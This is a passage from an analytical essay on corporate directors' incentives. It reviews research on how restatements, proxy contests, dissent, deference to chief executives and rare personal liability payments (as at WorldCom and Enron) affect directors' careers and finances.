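Directors of failing companies might lose other seats for reasons unrelated to the failure, such as being older, less able or tired of board work. None of the studies above can fully exclude this, because companies do not fail at random. *Shareholder Democracy in Play* (Vyacheslav Fos and Margarita Tsoutsoura, 2014) comes closest to solving the problem. It covers all proxy contests at US companies from 1996 to 2010. In a proxy contest, dissatisfied shareholders nominate their own candidates to run against the current directors, who usually run unopposed.

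*Career Consequences of Proxy Contests* (Fos, 2013) reports that more than 80% of the directors had left the targeted board four years after a contest. Over five years, the number of seats they held on other boards fell by more than 30%. Shareholders start contests at companies that are already doing badly, so poor performance may explain some of these losses.

To isolate the effect of the contest, Fos and Tsoutsoura used staggered boards, where directors serve overlapping terms of several years and only some are up for election at each annual meeting. Suppose shareholders start a contest at a company with nine directors, three of whom are up for election that year. The other six face the same poor results and angry shareholders, but shareholders cannot vote them out yet. The election schedule was fixed long before the contest, so it should be unrelated to how good each director is. If the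 three later lose more seats on other boards than the six, facing the vote is the likely cause.

Directors who were up for election lost an average of 0.65 seats on other boards, compared with 0.44 for directors who were not. The first figure is about 48% higher than the second, though the published paper reports a 58% difference. Directors whom shareholders removed lost an average of 0.81 seats elsewhere, compared with 0.36 for those who survived the vote. Independent directors lost more seats than insiders, and directors facing election received more press coverage than colleagues who were not.

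This is good evidence that a public challenge damages careers, but it is less encouraging as evidence about incentives. Directors can reduce the chance of a contest by overseeing the company well, but once one begins, two directors who had done equally good or bad work could suffer quite different losses because their terms ended in different years.

### Resignations and ordinary turnover

A director may choose to leave after a restatement, because guiding a board through one takes a great deal of time and the fee may no longer seem worth it. Companies rarely explain why a director left, and Srinivasan says he cannot rule out voluntary departures. Daniel Street reviewed the research in *The Consequences of Restatements for Outside Directors*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, and found it divided on whether boards push directors out or directors choose to go.

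Directors do not choose to lose votes, so the voting results for backdating and for directors named in lawsuits show real disapproval, at least at the company where the trouble occurred. Ertimur and colleagues also found 48 director departures from backdating companies that were announced without other news. Share prices rose by an average of 0.94% around these announcements, and by 2.40% in the 19 most severe cases. Investors seem to have welcomed these departures, although the samples are very small.

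Directors also leave boards in ordinary years. *Falling through the Glass Ceiling* (Liu, Malik and Schoenfeld, 2022), which used a much larger and more recent sample, found that a director had an 8.7% chance of leaving in a year without a restatement. At that rate, about 24% of directors would leave over any three years, half the turnover Srinivasan found after downward restatements.

Liu and colleagues also found much less turnover after restatements than Srinivasan did. They covered 6,887 public companies from 2001 to 2018, including 4,070 company-years with a restatement. The average departure rate in restatement years was 9.8%, only 1.1 percentage points above the ordinary rate. The two studies measure different things, since Liu and colleagues counted departures among all directors in a single year, after restatements of every size. But Srinivasan found that most departures came in the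 first two years, so the shorter period is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The heavy turnover of 1997–2001 is probably a poor guide to how likely a director is to leave after an average restatement now.

### Women and men

Liu and colleagues found a rise in departures only among women. In ordinary years, women were 0.7 percentage points less likely to leave than men on the same board. In the year after a restatement, women's departure rate rose by 1.1 points, while men's did not change significantly. The rise was greater for women who chaired the audit committee and for women on boards with a male chair.

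The comparison is between men and women on the same board in the same year, so the company's troubles cannot explain the gap. Liu and colleagues also checked whether the women had weaker credentials, less experience or more demands on their time, and none of these explained it. The women who left received fewer new seats at other companies than the men who left, so they were not leaving for better posts. When women left after a restatement, their replacements were 50% more likely to be men than in other years.

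Street's earlier review concluded the opposite, that women were less likely than men to lose seats after a restatement. The question is still open, but if Liu and colleagues are right, the penalty depends partly on a director's sex, which has no connection with how well the director monitored the accounts. Men on the same boards, who hold most of the seats, would then have little reason to fear an average restatement.

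### Leaving before the news breaks

Directors sometimes anticipate trouble at their companies. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, found that after independent directors left unexpectedly, their companies had worse stock returns and operating results, made worse acquisitions, and were more likely to restate their earnings or face a shareholder suit.

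When a company does worse after a director leaves, it may have suffered because it lost a good monitor, or the director may have left because the company was already in trouble. Deaths help separate these explanations, because a director who dies also leaves a gap on the board but did not choose when to leave. A summary by CFA Institute (2017) reports that this test supported the second explanation, that directors leave to avoid coming trouble.

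Studies that begin with the directors in office when bad news arrives omit those who left earlier. The best-informed directors may be among those omitted, in which case the studies measure what happened to people who did not notice the problem or decided to stay and fix it.

Dou (2017), in *Leaving before bad times*, found that directors who left shortly before a lawsuit or restatement lost more seats on other boards than directors who stayed through it, but fewer than those who left afterwards. Dou attributes the losses to the labor market rather than to directors choosing to give up seats. But companies presumably try to keep their most respected directors, so staying may be a sign of a good reputation as much as a way to protect one.

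Street and Hermanson (2019) reviewed the literature in *How do restatements affect outside directors and boards?* and concluded that losing board seats is the main risk directors face after a restatement, well ahead of legal liability, and that some directors reduce their losses by leaving first. This gives a director who discovers a problem a reason to resign quietly before anyone else finds out, rather than stay and press management to correct the accounts. If the company is likely to collapse anyway, resigning may do less damage to the director's career, but it does nothing for shareholders.

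Directors can also make a failure harder to notice. Gow, Wahid and Yu reported in 2018 that some directors leave failed companies out of their published biographies. A nominating committee can find the missing companies in public filings, but reputation is a weaker incentive when the committee has to search for them.

### Failures other than false accounts

Nearly all of this research concerns accounting, securities fraud, executive pay, bankruptcy or fights for control. Much less is known about directors' careers after a dangerous product, a data breach or an environmental disaster, and the accounting results may not apply to these cases. A restatement's severity has standard measures, such as the number of quarters the company had to correct, and a committee was formally responsible for the accounting. Few boards have a committee as clearly responsible for safety. Even when a committee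 was obviously to blame, as in the backdating scandal, there was no visible effect on directors' other seats.

### What a lost seat is worth

Fos estimated that after a proxy contest the median director loses a little more than one seat, which costs more than $1.9 million in income over the 12 years before retirement. That is about $160,000 a year. Fees have since risen. At the current S&P 500 average of about $336,000 a year, ten more years in a seat have a present value of about $2 million at a 10% discount rate.

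A restatement puts only part of this at risk. In Srinivasan's study, directors of restating companies lost 0.16 more seats on other boards, on average, than directors of matched companies, and were 15 percentage points more likely to leave their own board. The combined loss is 0.31 of a seat, worth about $600,000 over ten years at current S&P 500 fees. This estimate is high because most of the restating companies were much smaller than S&P 500 companies and probably paid less, many directors would have left within ten years anyway, and directors who lose a seat no longer have to spend time on it.

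Even so, the estimated career penalty is large compared with what directors lose on their shares. The median director in the main group owned $255,000 of the company's stock and lost about $33,500 when it announced the restatement. At a large company today, a director with $600,000 in shares would lose about $80,000 from the same 13% fall. The career penalty would exceed that loss even if it were only a quarter of the estimate above. A director without equity may therefore have nearly as much at stake in this kind of failure as a colleague with a typical shareholding.

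But the director's incentive to be careful depends on how far care reduces the risk. Companies restated their accounts in 7.5% of the years that Liu and colleagues studied, and most of those restatements were presumably less serious than the ones in Srinivasan's main group. Suppose closer attention to the accounts would lower the yearly chance of a serious restatement by one percentage point. For a director who would lose $600,000, that reduction is worth $6,000 a year, about what a director earns for five hours of board work.

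Directors who lose a seat also lose benefits other than pay. In a survey that Srinivasan cites, directors ranked the chance to learn, see new businesses, make contacts and contribute to society above their pay. But a director with no other public-company seats can lose only the one at the company that failed, which cuts the $600,000 estimate roughly in half.

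## Whether the market for directors rewards vigilance or agreement

Directors have reason to avoid false accounts and proxy contests if these cost them seats, but most boards face neither in a given year. In ordinary times, a director's prospects depend on whether the people who fill board seats want someone who questions management or someone who goes along with it. Researchers have found evidence of both preferences.

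### What a good or bad year is worth

Yermack (2002), in *Remuneration, Retention, and Reputation Incentives for Outside Directors*, followed 734 outside directors who joined the boards of Fortune 500 companies between 1994 and 1996. For up to five years, he tracked how the value of their stock and options, their chance of leaving the board, and the number of board seats they held elsewhere changed with their company's share price.

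Yermack (2004) estimated that pay, the chance of keeping the board seat and the chance of gaining others together gave an outside director about 11 cents for every $1,000 rise in the company's value. A typical swing in performance (one standard deviation) changed a director's wealth by about $285,000. At the 11-cent rate, if poor oversight cost a $50 billion company $500 million, each outside director would lose about $55,000.

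A director without equity has only board seats at stake, and the 2002 version of Yermack's paper gives a rough idea of how much they matter. Directors had a 4.6% chance of leaving in any year. If the company's shares did worse than the market by one standard deviation, that chance rose by about 0.9 percentage points. If the shares beat the market by that much for two years in a row, the average director gained about 0.2 seats on other boards. Yermack valued a seat at roughly $1 million, so the extra seats were worth about $200,000, and the change in the risk of leaving was worth less than $10,000.

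He still thought pay mattered much more than seats, because stock and options made some directors rich. His result for new seats was not significant when he looked at only the first two or three years, or when he measured performance by accounting profits.

These figures show that directors benefit from serving at successful companies, but not that they benefit from good oversight, since a director may simply have joined the right board at the right time. Yermack also pointed out that directors sometimes lose seats because they served shareholders well, for instance by agreeing to sell the company or openly challenging ineffective managers. These losses look like failures when directors' success is measured by the number of seats they hold.

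### More effort on more prestigious boards

If directors care about their reputations, they should work hardest where the most people will notice. *Independent director incentives* (Masulis and Mobbs, 2013) tested this on independent directors of about 1,500 large US companies from 1997 to 2006. It ranked each director's seats by company market value and compared attendance, since companies must disclose when a director misses more than a quarter of a year's meetings. Directors missed that many meetings 3.1% of the time at their smallest company and 2.1% of the time at their largest. One director had no such absences at the brewer Anheuser-Busch but had them in two years at Affymetrix, a smaller company.

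Large companies differ from small ones in many ways, so Masulis and Mobbs also looked for cases in which a seat became relatively more prestigious without any change at the company itself. Suppose a director sits on the boards of companies A and B, and B's market value collapses. A may now be the director's most prestigious seat, although nothing has happened there. In 319 such cases, the directors' attendance at A improved relative to that of their fellow board members. The effect was stronger in the 81 cases where A's value had not risen.

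Attendance shows only minimal diligence. Masulis and Mobbs provide better evidence of monitoring. They found that poor performance was more likely to lead to a chief executive's forced departure when more of the independent directors considered the board one of their most prestigious. Masulis (2013) concluded from a follow-up study that directors care more about their reputations than about keeping a prestigious seat.

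But some of this effort comes at the expense of other companies. Renjie and Verwijmeren found that directors spend less time and energy monitoring one company when their other boards distract them. Masulis and Mobbs found that directors were quick to leave their lower-ranked boards when performance declined, which is when those boards needed them most. Nearly half of the independent directors in their sample had only one seat in the database, so the ranking can't be used to learn what motivates them.

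### Public stands on takeovers

Takeover defenses give a clearer test of whether directors gain by opposing management. They protect managers' jobs but can deprive shareholders of the chance to sell at a high price. Coles and Hoi (2003), in *New Evidence on the Market for Directors*, studied Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 1310, a 1990 law that gave companies in the state several protections against hostile takeovers but let their boards opt out.

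Directors who rejected all the protections were three times as likely to gain seats elsewhere as directors who kept them all. They were also 30% more likely to keep their seat at the Pennsylvania company. However, Coles and Hoi found that nonexecutive directors accounted for the gain in outside seats, while executives accounted for the better odds of staying.

Boards made this choice as a group, so the comparison is between companies. Those that opted out may have had more demanding investors, or directors who were already sought after. *The Consequences to Directors for Deploying Poison Pills* (Johnson, 2024) partly avoids this problem by comparing directors within the same company. A poison pill lets existing shareholders buy new shares cheaply if a hostile bidder acquires a large stake, which makes the takeover much more expensive.

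Nonexecutive directors who had adopted a poison pill received fewer shareholder votes, lost more seats across all their boards and gained fewer new ones. The penalties were greatest when the pill was relatively costly to the company. Share prices rose on average when these directors died unexpectedly but fell when other directors did, so investors apparently thought the companies were better off without the directors who had adopted pills.

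Both studies support the idea that the market for directors can reward vigilance, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. The decisions were public, and many large investors already had firm opinions about takeover defenses. Investors are less likely to hear about a director's quiet objection to a risky product, or to have a firm opinion on it.

### Recorded dissent in China

In the United States and most other major markets, companies do not publish how individual directors vote. China has required this since 2004. When an independent director dissents, the company must disclose the director's name, the subject of the proposal and the director's opinion. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses these disclosures to study which directors dissent and what happens to them.

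Jiang and colleagues found 859 proposals from 2004 to 2012 on which at least one independent director had voted against or abstained. Most concerned investments and restructuring, deals with related companies, accounting, or appointments. They then compared directors who had voted on the same proposal, so neither a bad proposal nor a badly run company can explain why one director dissented and another did not.

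The dissenters tended to be younger than their colleagues, which fits Holmstrom's prediction that career concerns weaken as retirement approaches. They also tended to hold more board seats and appear more often in the newspapers. Age mattered most among directors who already had a public reputation. Among those mentioned in leading newspapers, being ten years older lowered the chance of dissent by 22.5 percentage points, from an average of 45.6%. Age made almost no difference for directors with no other board seats.

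Chinese rules also limit independent directors to two three-year terms, so only those in their first term can hope for reappointment. First-term directors were about five percentage points less likely to dissent than those in their second term. The gap remained after Jiang and colleagues accounted for years of service in the industry, so lack of experience does not explain it. Directors who ran other companies were the least likely to dissent, and lawyers were the most likely.

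| What happened afterwards | Dissenters | Directors who did not dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Won reappointment | 44.6% | 55.6% |
| Left before the term ended | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Seats lost at other companies, among directors with several seats | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Dissenters were more likely to lose their seat at the company they had criticized. They did not lose more seats elsewhere, so they were probably not just tired of board work. Over the next three years, they gained on average 0.15 more seats at other companies than colleagues from the same board.

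A first-term director who dissents loses about 0.11 of a seat through the lower chance of reappointment and gains 0.15 of a seat elsewhere, so the two effects are close. A director in a final term has no reappointment to lose, and so has more reason to dissent. The gain in new seats came almost entirely from directors who were not yet well known, perhaps because observers learn more from one vote by a stranger than from one by someone with an established record.

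Some directors may dissent to protect themselves. Chinese regulators almost always investigate after a dissenting vote, and they treat dissenters more leniently. When they sanctioned a company, they penalized about 44% of its independent directors, but Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissenting reduced a director's chance of a penalty to about 31%. According to *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, Chinese directors are more likely to vote against management after another director in their network is penalized for negligence. Career concerns and fear of punishment are hard to separate here, because a penalty also damages a director's career.

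In *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, Du and Tang (2018) report that in China, investors seemed to value effective monitoring, but vigilant directors tended to lose more directorships and received no reward in the long run. They suggest that companies may prefer lax directors because managers find them easier to control.

Dissent was also very rare, occurring in about 0.6% of Chinese board meetings, and 92% of the disputed proposals passed anyway. A study of Israeli board minutes that Jiang and colleagues cite similarly found that directors disagreed with the chief executive in about 2% of meetings. Dissent in China mainly influenced investors and banks. Share prices fell by 2.0% to 2.6% on average around the announcement, and banks lent the companies less in the following years.

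### Agreeing with the chief executive

The best evidence that the market rewards agreement comes from Westphal and Stern's *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom* (2006). In January 2000 they surveyed senior managers at 350 large and mid-sized US companies and received usable answers from 1,012 managers. They asked how often the managers complimented their CEO, challenged the CEO's opinions or did the CEO personal favors, and combined the answers into a measure of ingratiation. They also asked the CEOs about the same managers, and the CEOs' answers closely matched the managers' own.

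The main test covered managers with no outside board seats and tracked who gained one in the next two years. Compared with an average manager, one who challenged the chief executive one time fewer in a year, paid two more compliments and did one more favor was 64% more likely to join a board on which the chief executive served.

Managers who deferred to their chief executive seem to have won board seats because the chief executive recommended them. Westphal and Stern asked members of nominating committees to name who had recommended each candidate. Once they accounted for the chief executive's recommendation, the remaining effect of ingratiation was not significant. Ingratiation also had no significant effect on appointments to boards with no connection to the chief executive. If ambition or charm explained both the flattery and the appointments, these managers should have won more seats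 on those boards too.

Managers who had flattered their own chief executive also tended to flatter the chief executive of the company whose board they joined (the correlation was 0.42). So flattery as a route to the boardroom selects people who are less likely to challenge management.

A second study, Westphal and Stern's *Flattery will get you everywhere (especially if you are a male caucasian)* (2007), surveyed 760 sitting outside directors. Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* reports that the directors best at currying favor with fellow directors gained more influence than those most involved in governance. Women and members of ethnic minorities gained less from ingratiation than white men, and suffered more for monitoring management. Westphal told the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007) that boards expect directors to defer to the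 chief executive's judgment and respect senior managers' authority.

Directors can also suffer without losing a seat. Westphal and Stern describe earlier research by Westphal and Poonam Khanna on directors who had helped to reduce a chief executive's control over decisions. Directors at other companies invited them to fewer informal meetings, asked for their advice less often and were less likely to build on their comments. For someone who joined a board mainly for the contacts and companionship, this treatment could matter more than the fee.

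Deference can be disguised. Ithai Stern and Westphal later interviewed 42 managers and chief executives about subtler forms of flattery. According to Kellogg Insight's *Corporate Sweet Talk*, effective methods include presenting a compliment as a request for advice and arguing for a while before accepting the other person's opinion. A director who argues before agreeing could easily pass for an independent thinker.

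These studies are old and rely on self-reports. Chief executives also had more say over nominations in 2000 than they do today, so deference may be less useful now. But directors in PwC's 2026 survey cared far more about a candidate's fit with the board's culture than about specialized expertise, which suggests that being agreeable still helps.

### Who fills the seat and what they can see

Jiang and colleagues cite a 1990 argument by Steven Kaplan and David Reishus that boards keep directors largely for their loyalty but choose new ones largely for their reputation. The argument fits the Chinese results, where dissenters did worse at their own company and better elsewhere, but it does not explain why deferential managers won new seats in the United States.

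The results may differ because different people saw how each group behaved. The American managers had earned their recommendation in private from a chief executive who liked their behavior, while the Pennsylvania directors and the Chinese dissenters had taken positions that shareholders, regulators and other companies could see. Levit and Malenko model these two kinds of reputation.

Shareholder attention also matters. Liu, Low and colleagues (2019) found in *Monitoring the Monitor* that distracted institutional investors were less likely to discipline ineffective directors. Companies then appointed such directors more often, and their boards performed worse.

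American directors probably depend more on the good opinion of chief executives than Chinese directors do. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, executives of other companies made up 14% of the independent directors, compared with about half in the United States. The same dissenting vote might therefore bring an American director fewer new board seats.

Secrecy makes this worse, because the chief executive and the other directors always know who objected. If the vote stays private, the director pays whatever price they impose and gets no credit from anyone else. Consider again the director on a flat $150,000 a year whose safety staff want to delay a product. Ten more years in the seat are worth about $920,000 today, at a 10% discount rate. Suppose the director votes for the delay, and the consequences are the same as for a Chinese dissenter in a first term:

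- The chance of keeping the seat falls by 11 percentage points, which costs the director about $101,000.
- If other companies learn of the vote, the director gains 0.15 of a similar seat, worth about $138,000.
- If they do not learn of it, the director gains nothing to offset the $101,000.

Staying quiet costs the director much less. The staff put the chance of serious harm at 2%, so even if harm cost the director 0.31 of a seat, the estimated penalty for a serious restatement, the expected loss would be less than $6,000. These amounts are illustrative, since nobody has measured how much a dissenting vote costs a director in the United States. In this example, though, making the dissenting vote public turns a loss of about $101,000 into a gain of about $37,000, so what outsiders can see may matter more than how much the director cares about reputation.

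Where managers control most nominations, however, publicity would probably hurt the director, as Levit and Malenko's model predicts.

### Risks that never appeared

None of these studies measures what happens to the reputation of a director who blocked a risk that never appeared. The Chinese records come closest, because about 8% of the disputed proposals failed. That is only about 70 proposals, and Jiang and colleagues did not separately report the later careers of the directors who blocked them.

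Many successful objections never reach a vote. A director may raise a concern over the phone, and management may change the plan or drop it. Jiang and colleagues note that managers who want to avoid dissent are less likely to propose something dubious if they expect the board to resist. A very effective director could therefore have a record of only yes votes.

Even a complete record of votes would not show whether a director was right. If a board delays a product after a warning from staff and nobody gets hurt, observers cannot tell whether the warning was correct. The same problem arises when a board acts publicly, as OpenAI's did when it dismissed its chief executive in 2023, because nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

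Observers could instead judge the director's reasoning, but they would need the board papers and the staff's analysis, which companies keep confidential. Occasionally a rival goes ahead with nearly the same product and causes harm, which gives observers the missing comparison. None of these researchers looked for such cases, so their work doesn't show whether directors at the more cautious company gain seats afterwards.

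## How rarely directors pay from their own pockets

Reputation is an unreliable incentive because outsiders often cannot see what a director did. Lawsuits could in principle be more reliable, because lawyers can demand board papers and question directors under oath. But lawsuits give directors a financial reason to be careful only if they might have to pay from their own pockets, which they hardly ever do.

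Black and colleagues looked for every case from 1980 to 2005 in which an outside director of a US public company made an out-of-pocket payment, and found thirteen. They counted a payment as out-of-pocket if the director personally paid damages, settlement money or legal costs without repayment from the company, an insurer or anyone else.

### The search for personal payments

No public record shows who pays when directors settle a lawsuit, and settlement documents are sometimes vague about it on purpose. So besides searching court decisions, news reports and the records of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Black and colleagues interviewed senior partners at 24 law firms that sue companies and 67 that mostly defend companies or their insurers. They also interviewed executives at eight large insurers and seven insurance brokers. Quite often, one person remembered outside directors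 paying, but another explained that insurance had covered the payment or that the director was really an executive.

They may have missed some payments, especially early ones, but doubt they missed many. They left out insider trading, since directors can easily avoid that risk by not trading. They also did not search for payments under industry-specific laws, such as banking laws.

Ten of the thirteen cases concerned failures of oversight:

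| Company | Year | What outside directors paid | Company's finances and insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldCom | 2005 | $24.75 million | Bankrupt; insurers disputed the cover |
| Enron | 2004–2005 | $13 million, plus $1.5 million in a pension case | Bankrupt; insurance far below the losses |
| Independent Energy Holdings | 2003 | Part of a $2 million payment | Bankrupt; low, disputed insurance |
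| Unnamed company | About 2000 | Low millions | Insolvent; low, disputed insurance |
| Trans Union | 1985 | $1.35 million | Solvent and insured |
| Unnamed company | Mid-2000s | $300,000–$400,000 | Bankrupt; low, disputed insurance |
| Ramtek | 1992 | $300,000 plus legal fees | Insolvent; no insurance |
| Unnamed company | About 2000 | About $50,000 in legal fees | Insolvent; low, disputed insurance |
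| Baldwin-United | 1985 | Legal fees, amount unknown | Insolvent; no insurance |
| Peregrine Systems | 2000s | Legal fees, amount unknown | Bankrupt; low, disputed insurance |

The other three cases were about loyalty or directors' own pay. Frank Walsh, a director of Tyco, returned a $20 million fee the board had not known about and paid a $2.5 million fine. Directors of Lone Star Steakhouse gave up the benefit of a change they had made to their own stock options. Outside directors of Fuqua Industries contributed to a settlement over a deal with a related company because their insurer had gone bankrupt.

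Investors filed 3,239 federal securities class actions (suits on behalf of everyone who bought the shares) against public companies from 1991 to 2004, and 1,754 of these had settled by the end of 2004. Outside directors were defendants in about 19% of the suits filed from 2000 to 2003. If that share held for the whole period, investors sued outside directors in roughly 600 cases. The directors paid some of their own money in six of these cases (about 1%), and in two of the six they paid only legal fees.

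Outside directors were defendants in only about 25 trials over the whole period. They lost seven but paid personally after only one, the Trans Union case (*Smith v. Van Gorkom*). The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1985 that Trans Union's directors had sold the company without properly informing themselves. The case then settled for $23.5 million, of which insurance covered $10 million. The buyer paid the rest and asked only that each director give $135,000 to charity. Trans Union's chief executive made the donation for several directors who would have struggled to afford it.

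The known payments in the ten oversight cases add up to about $45 million. If the United States had 5,000 public companies with six outside directors each, the payments would average less than $60 per director per year. At today's S&P 500 fees, a director earns that in about four minutes of work. Nearly 90% of the money came from the directors of WorldCom and Enron.

### The layers of protection

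Shareholders who want a director's own money have to get past several layers of protection.

Shareholders who sue directors must first avoid early dismissal. The business judgment rule protects most board decisions, even those that turn out badly. In a derivative suit, shareholders sue on the company's behalf. Because the claim belongs to the company, they must also either ask the board to sue or give specific facts showing that the board could not consider the request fairly. Even if they meet this requirement, the company can appoint a committee of independent directors, who may recommend dropping the case.

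A company's charter can also include an exculpation clause, which frees directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Almost every public company incorporated in Delaware has one. Shareholders who want damages for poor oversight must therefore show something close to a conscious disregard of duty. In a case over a huge severance payment at Disney, the judge thought the directors had fallen well short of best practice but did not hold them liable. Exculpation does not apply to claims under federal securities law, which has its own standards.

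If a claim survives, the company usually pays the director's legal costs and, where the law allows, damages and settlements. This is called indemnification. Delaware law allows it if the director acted in good faith, and almost all public companies promise as much as the law permits. In a derivative suit, however, any damages go to the company, so it would be paying itself if it reimbursed the directors. It can normally cover only their legal costs.

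Directors' and officers' (D&O) insurance, which the company buys, covers much of what indemnification does not. A typical policy has three parts:

- Side A pays directors and officers directly when the company cannot indemnify them.
- Side B repays the company for what it spends on indemnifying them.
- Side C covers claims against the company itself.

These parts often share a single limit, so claims against the company can use up money that its directors need. Some companies therefore buy a separate Side A policy for individuals, or one only for outside directors. Policies usually exclude deliberate fraud and illegal personal profit, but these exclusions are narrow, so a director who knowingly neglected the job could lose both exculpation and indemnification and still be insured.

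The insurance can still fail. If a finance chief lied on the application, for example, the insurer might cancel the cover for everyone, including directors who knew nothing about the lie. Companies can negotiate a clause that protects innocent directors from this. Black and colleagues thought a well-designed policy would have prevented most of the out-of-pocket payments they found.

Finally, directors are helped by the fact that everyone has an interest in settling within the policy limit. Executives want to avoid a damaging trial, and outside directors don't want to risk their savings or reputations. Plaintiffs' lawyers usually earn nothing if they lose, and if they prove deliberate fraud, they may lose access to the insurance money. An insurer that unreasonably refuses to settle may have to pay the whole judgment, even the part above the policy limit. It would also have to keep paying the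 defense lawyers, whom the defendants choose.

### A $200 million claim with $150 million of insurance

Suppose investors sue a company and its directors over false accounts, and both sides think $200 million is a fair settlement. The company has $150 million of D&O insurance.

If the company is solvent, the insurer pays $150 million, the company pays $50 million and the directors pay nothing. Defense costs would also come out of the policy, but the company could make up the difference. The investors have little reason to pursue the directors, because the company is liable for the full amount and the case against it is easier to prove.

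If the company is bankrupt and has nothing to contribute, nobody is obliged to pay the other $50 million on the directors' behalf. Suppose defense lawyers have already used $20 million of the policy, leaving $130 million, and a trial would use another $30 million. The investors can settle for $130 million now. A trial would leave $100 million, so even if they were certain to win, they would have to collect more than $30 million from individuals to come out ahead.

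Outside directors usually owe only their own share of the damages under federal securities law. If a jury put 10% of the blame on them, they would owe $20 million, which is less than the cost of the trial. The investors would do better to settle for the $130 million and accept a shortfall of $70 million, so the directors again pay nothing.

This changes if the directors are rich and more clearly at fault. Suppose they have $100 million between them and a jury might assign them 40% of the blame. A trial could then bring in $80 million from the directors on top of the remaining $100 million of insurance. The investors can credibly refuse the $130 million, and the directors may offer some of their own money to avoid a trial.

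In a derivative suit, even a solvent company could not supply the missing $50 million, because the directors would owe the $200 million to the company itself. The directors would depend on the insurance, and shareholders' lawyers would have a strong incentive to settle for $150 million or less.

### When directors do pay

Black and colleagues call the most dangerous situation for outside directors a "perfect storm". It has three conditions:

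- The company is insolvent, and its insurance is too small to cover the likely damages.
- Investors have a large claim under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, or an unusually strong claim that the directors deceived them deliberately or recklessly.
- Enough of the people at fault are also wealthy enough to be worth pursuing.

Section 11 makes directors answerable for the document that a company files before it sells shares or bonds to the public. If the document contains an important false statement, outside directors are liable to the buyers unless they prove that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. For figures approved by an outside auditor, directors need only show that there was no good reason to doubt them.

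Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 in effect holds directors to a negligence standard, with the burden of proof on the director. Most other securities claims come under Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which is much harder to use against outside directors. Investors must show that a director knew a statement was false or was extremely reckless about it, and they need specific evidence before they can demand the company's documents. Courts dismissed the Section 10(b) claims against the outside directors of WorldCom and Enron but let the Section 11 claims proceed.

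A director's exposure to liability depends heavily on whether the company happened to sell securities while its accounts were false. Black and colleagues thought that Disney's directors might have behaved as badly as those of WorldCom and Enron, or worse, but they faced no comparable claim over a public offering. Section 11 does not apply to directors of a company that has never made a registered public offering.

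WorldCom, a telecommunications company, met or very nearly met all three conditions. It went bankrupt in 2002 after executives hid billions of dollars in costs. During the fraud it had made two of the largest bond sales in history, so its directors faced a Section 11 claim of $11 billion. It had $100 million of insurance, part of it already spent on legal costs, and the insurers were trying to cancel the policy because of alleged fraud in the application. They eventually contributed $35 million.

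WorldCom's twelve outside directors paid $24.75 million of their own money, or about $2 million each, to settle a lawsuit by investors. This was reportedly a fifth of their combined wealth, excluding their main homes, retirement accounts and some marital property. Investigators had found the directors very passive, but concluded that executives had hidden the fraud from them and that the auditor had reassured them. Investors recovered more than $6 billion, of which the directors contributed less than half of one percent. The New York State pension fund, which led the suit, wanted the directors' payment to serve as a warning to other boards.

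Investors in the energy company Enron claimed about $25 billion, including $1 billion under Section 11, and only $200 million of insurance was left. Ten outside directors paid $13 million, which was 10% of what they had received from selling Enron shares while the fraud was inflating the price. Enron's directors also paid $1.5 million to settle a US Department of Labor case over employees' retirement plans.

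Under Enron's formula, a director without equity would have owed investors nothing. Such directors are also harder to sue under Section 10(b), because they have no shares to sell, and suspiciously timed sales are one of the main signs that an outside director knew about a fraud. More than half of the complaints in securities class actions allege insider trading. Brochet and Srinivasan found that investors more often named directors who had sold shares as defendants, which also suggests that directors without stock are less attractive targets.

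Even blameless directors may pay if the company is bankrupt and has little or no insurance, because they would have to fund their own defense. Black and colleagues call this situation "can't afford to win". At Ramtek, a computer graphics company with no D&O insurance, two audit committee members paid $300,000 to settle, which was less than it would have cost them to go to trial and win.

### The same result in other countries

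Personal payments are also very rare in countries with quite different laws. Cheffins, Black and Klausner (2005), in *Liability Risk for Outside Directors*, compared the United States with Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. They found that the risk of being held liable varied widely, but directors in all seven countries were very unlikely to pay anything themselves.

American directors face many lawsuits, but someone else nearly always pays. In the other countries that Black and colleagues reviewed, shareholders seldom sue. The loser there generally has to pay at least part of the winner's legal costs, so it is risky to sue an outside director who may well win. At the time of the review, France, Germany and Japan also had almost no way for shareholders to combine their claims in a single suit. D&O insurance was less developed outside the United States, mainly because directors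 had less need for it.

Black and colleagues knew of only five cases since 1990 in which outside directors in the other countries had paid damages or settlements themselves. Four were in Australia and one was in Canada, and government officials led all five. Private investors rarely sue unless they expect to recover more than they spend, but a regulator may accept a loss to make an example of someone.

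Outside banking, Black and colleagues found only one case up to 2005 in which American regulators had made outside directors pay for poor oversight: the Department of Labor's case over Enron. They found no case in which the SEC had obtained a civil penalty from an outside director for an oversight failure. The likely maximum penalty was only $100,000 per offense. But the SEC required people who settled such cases to pay the penalty themselves, so even a modest fine could cost a director more out of pocket than a $200 million class action.

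The similar results in seven countries might show that low personal liability works well. They might also show that directors and their companies are good at protecting themselves, since legislatures have repeatedly reduced directors' liability after a frightening case. The comparison alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Lawsuits since 2005

The count of thirteen ends in 2005. For *How protective is D & O insurance in securities class actions?*, Klausner, Hegland and Goforth later collected data on who pays for settlements. They found that nearly all the class actions that courts did not dismiss were settled, and that D&O insurance was "quite protective".

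AEGIS's *Recent D&O Claims Developments* (2025) reports that new federal securities class actions increased by about 5% in 2024, the second modest rise after a four-year decline.

Executives do sometimes pay large amounts. In 2021, Volkswagen agreed to a $351 million settlement in Germany over its diesel emissions scandal. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Recent D&O Claims Developments* (2022), four former executives contributed their own money, in amounts of up to $10 million. They had been running the company, so their payments are weak evidence of the risk to outside directors.

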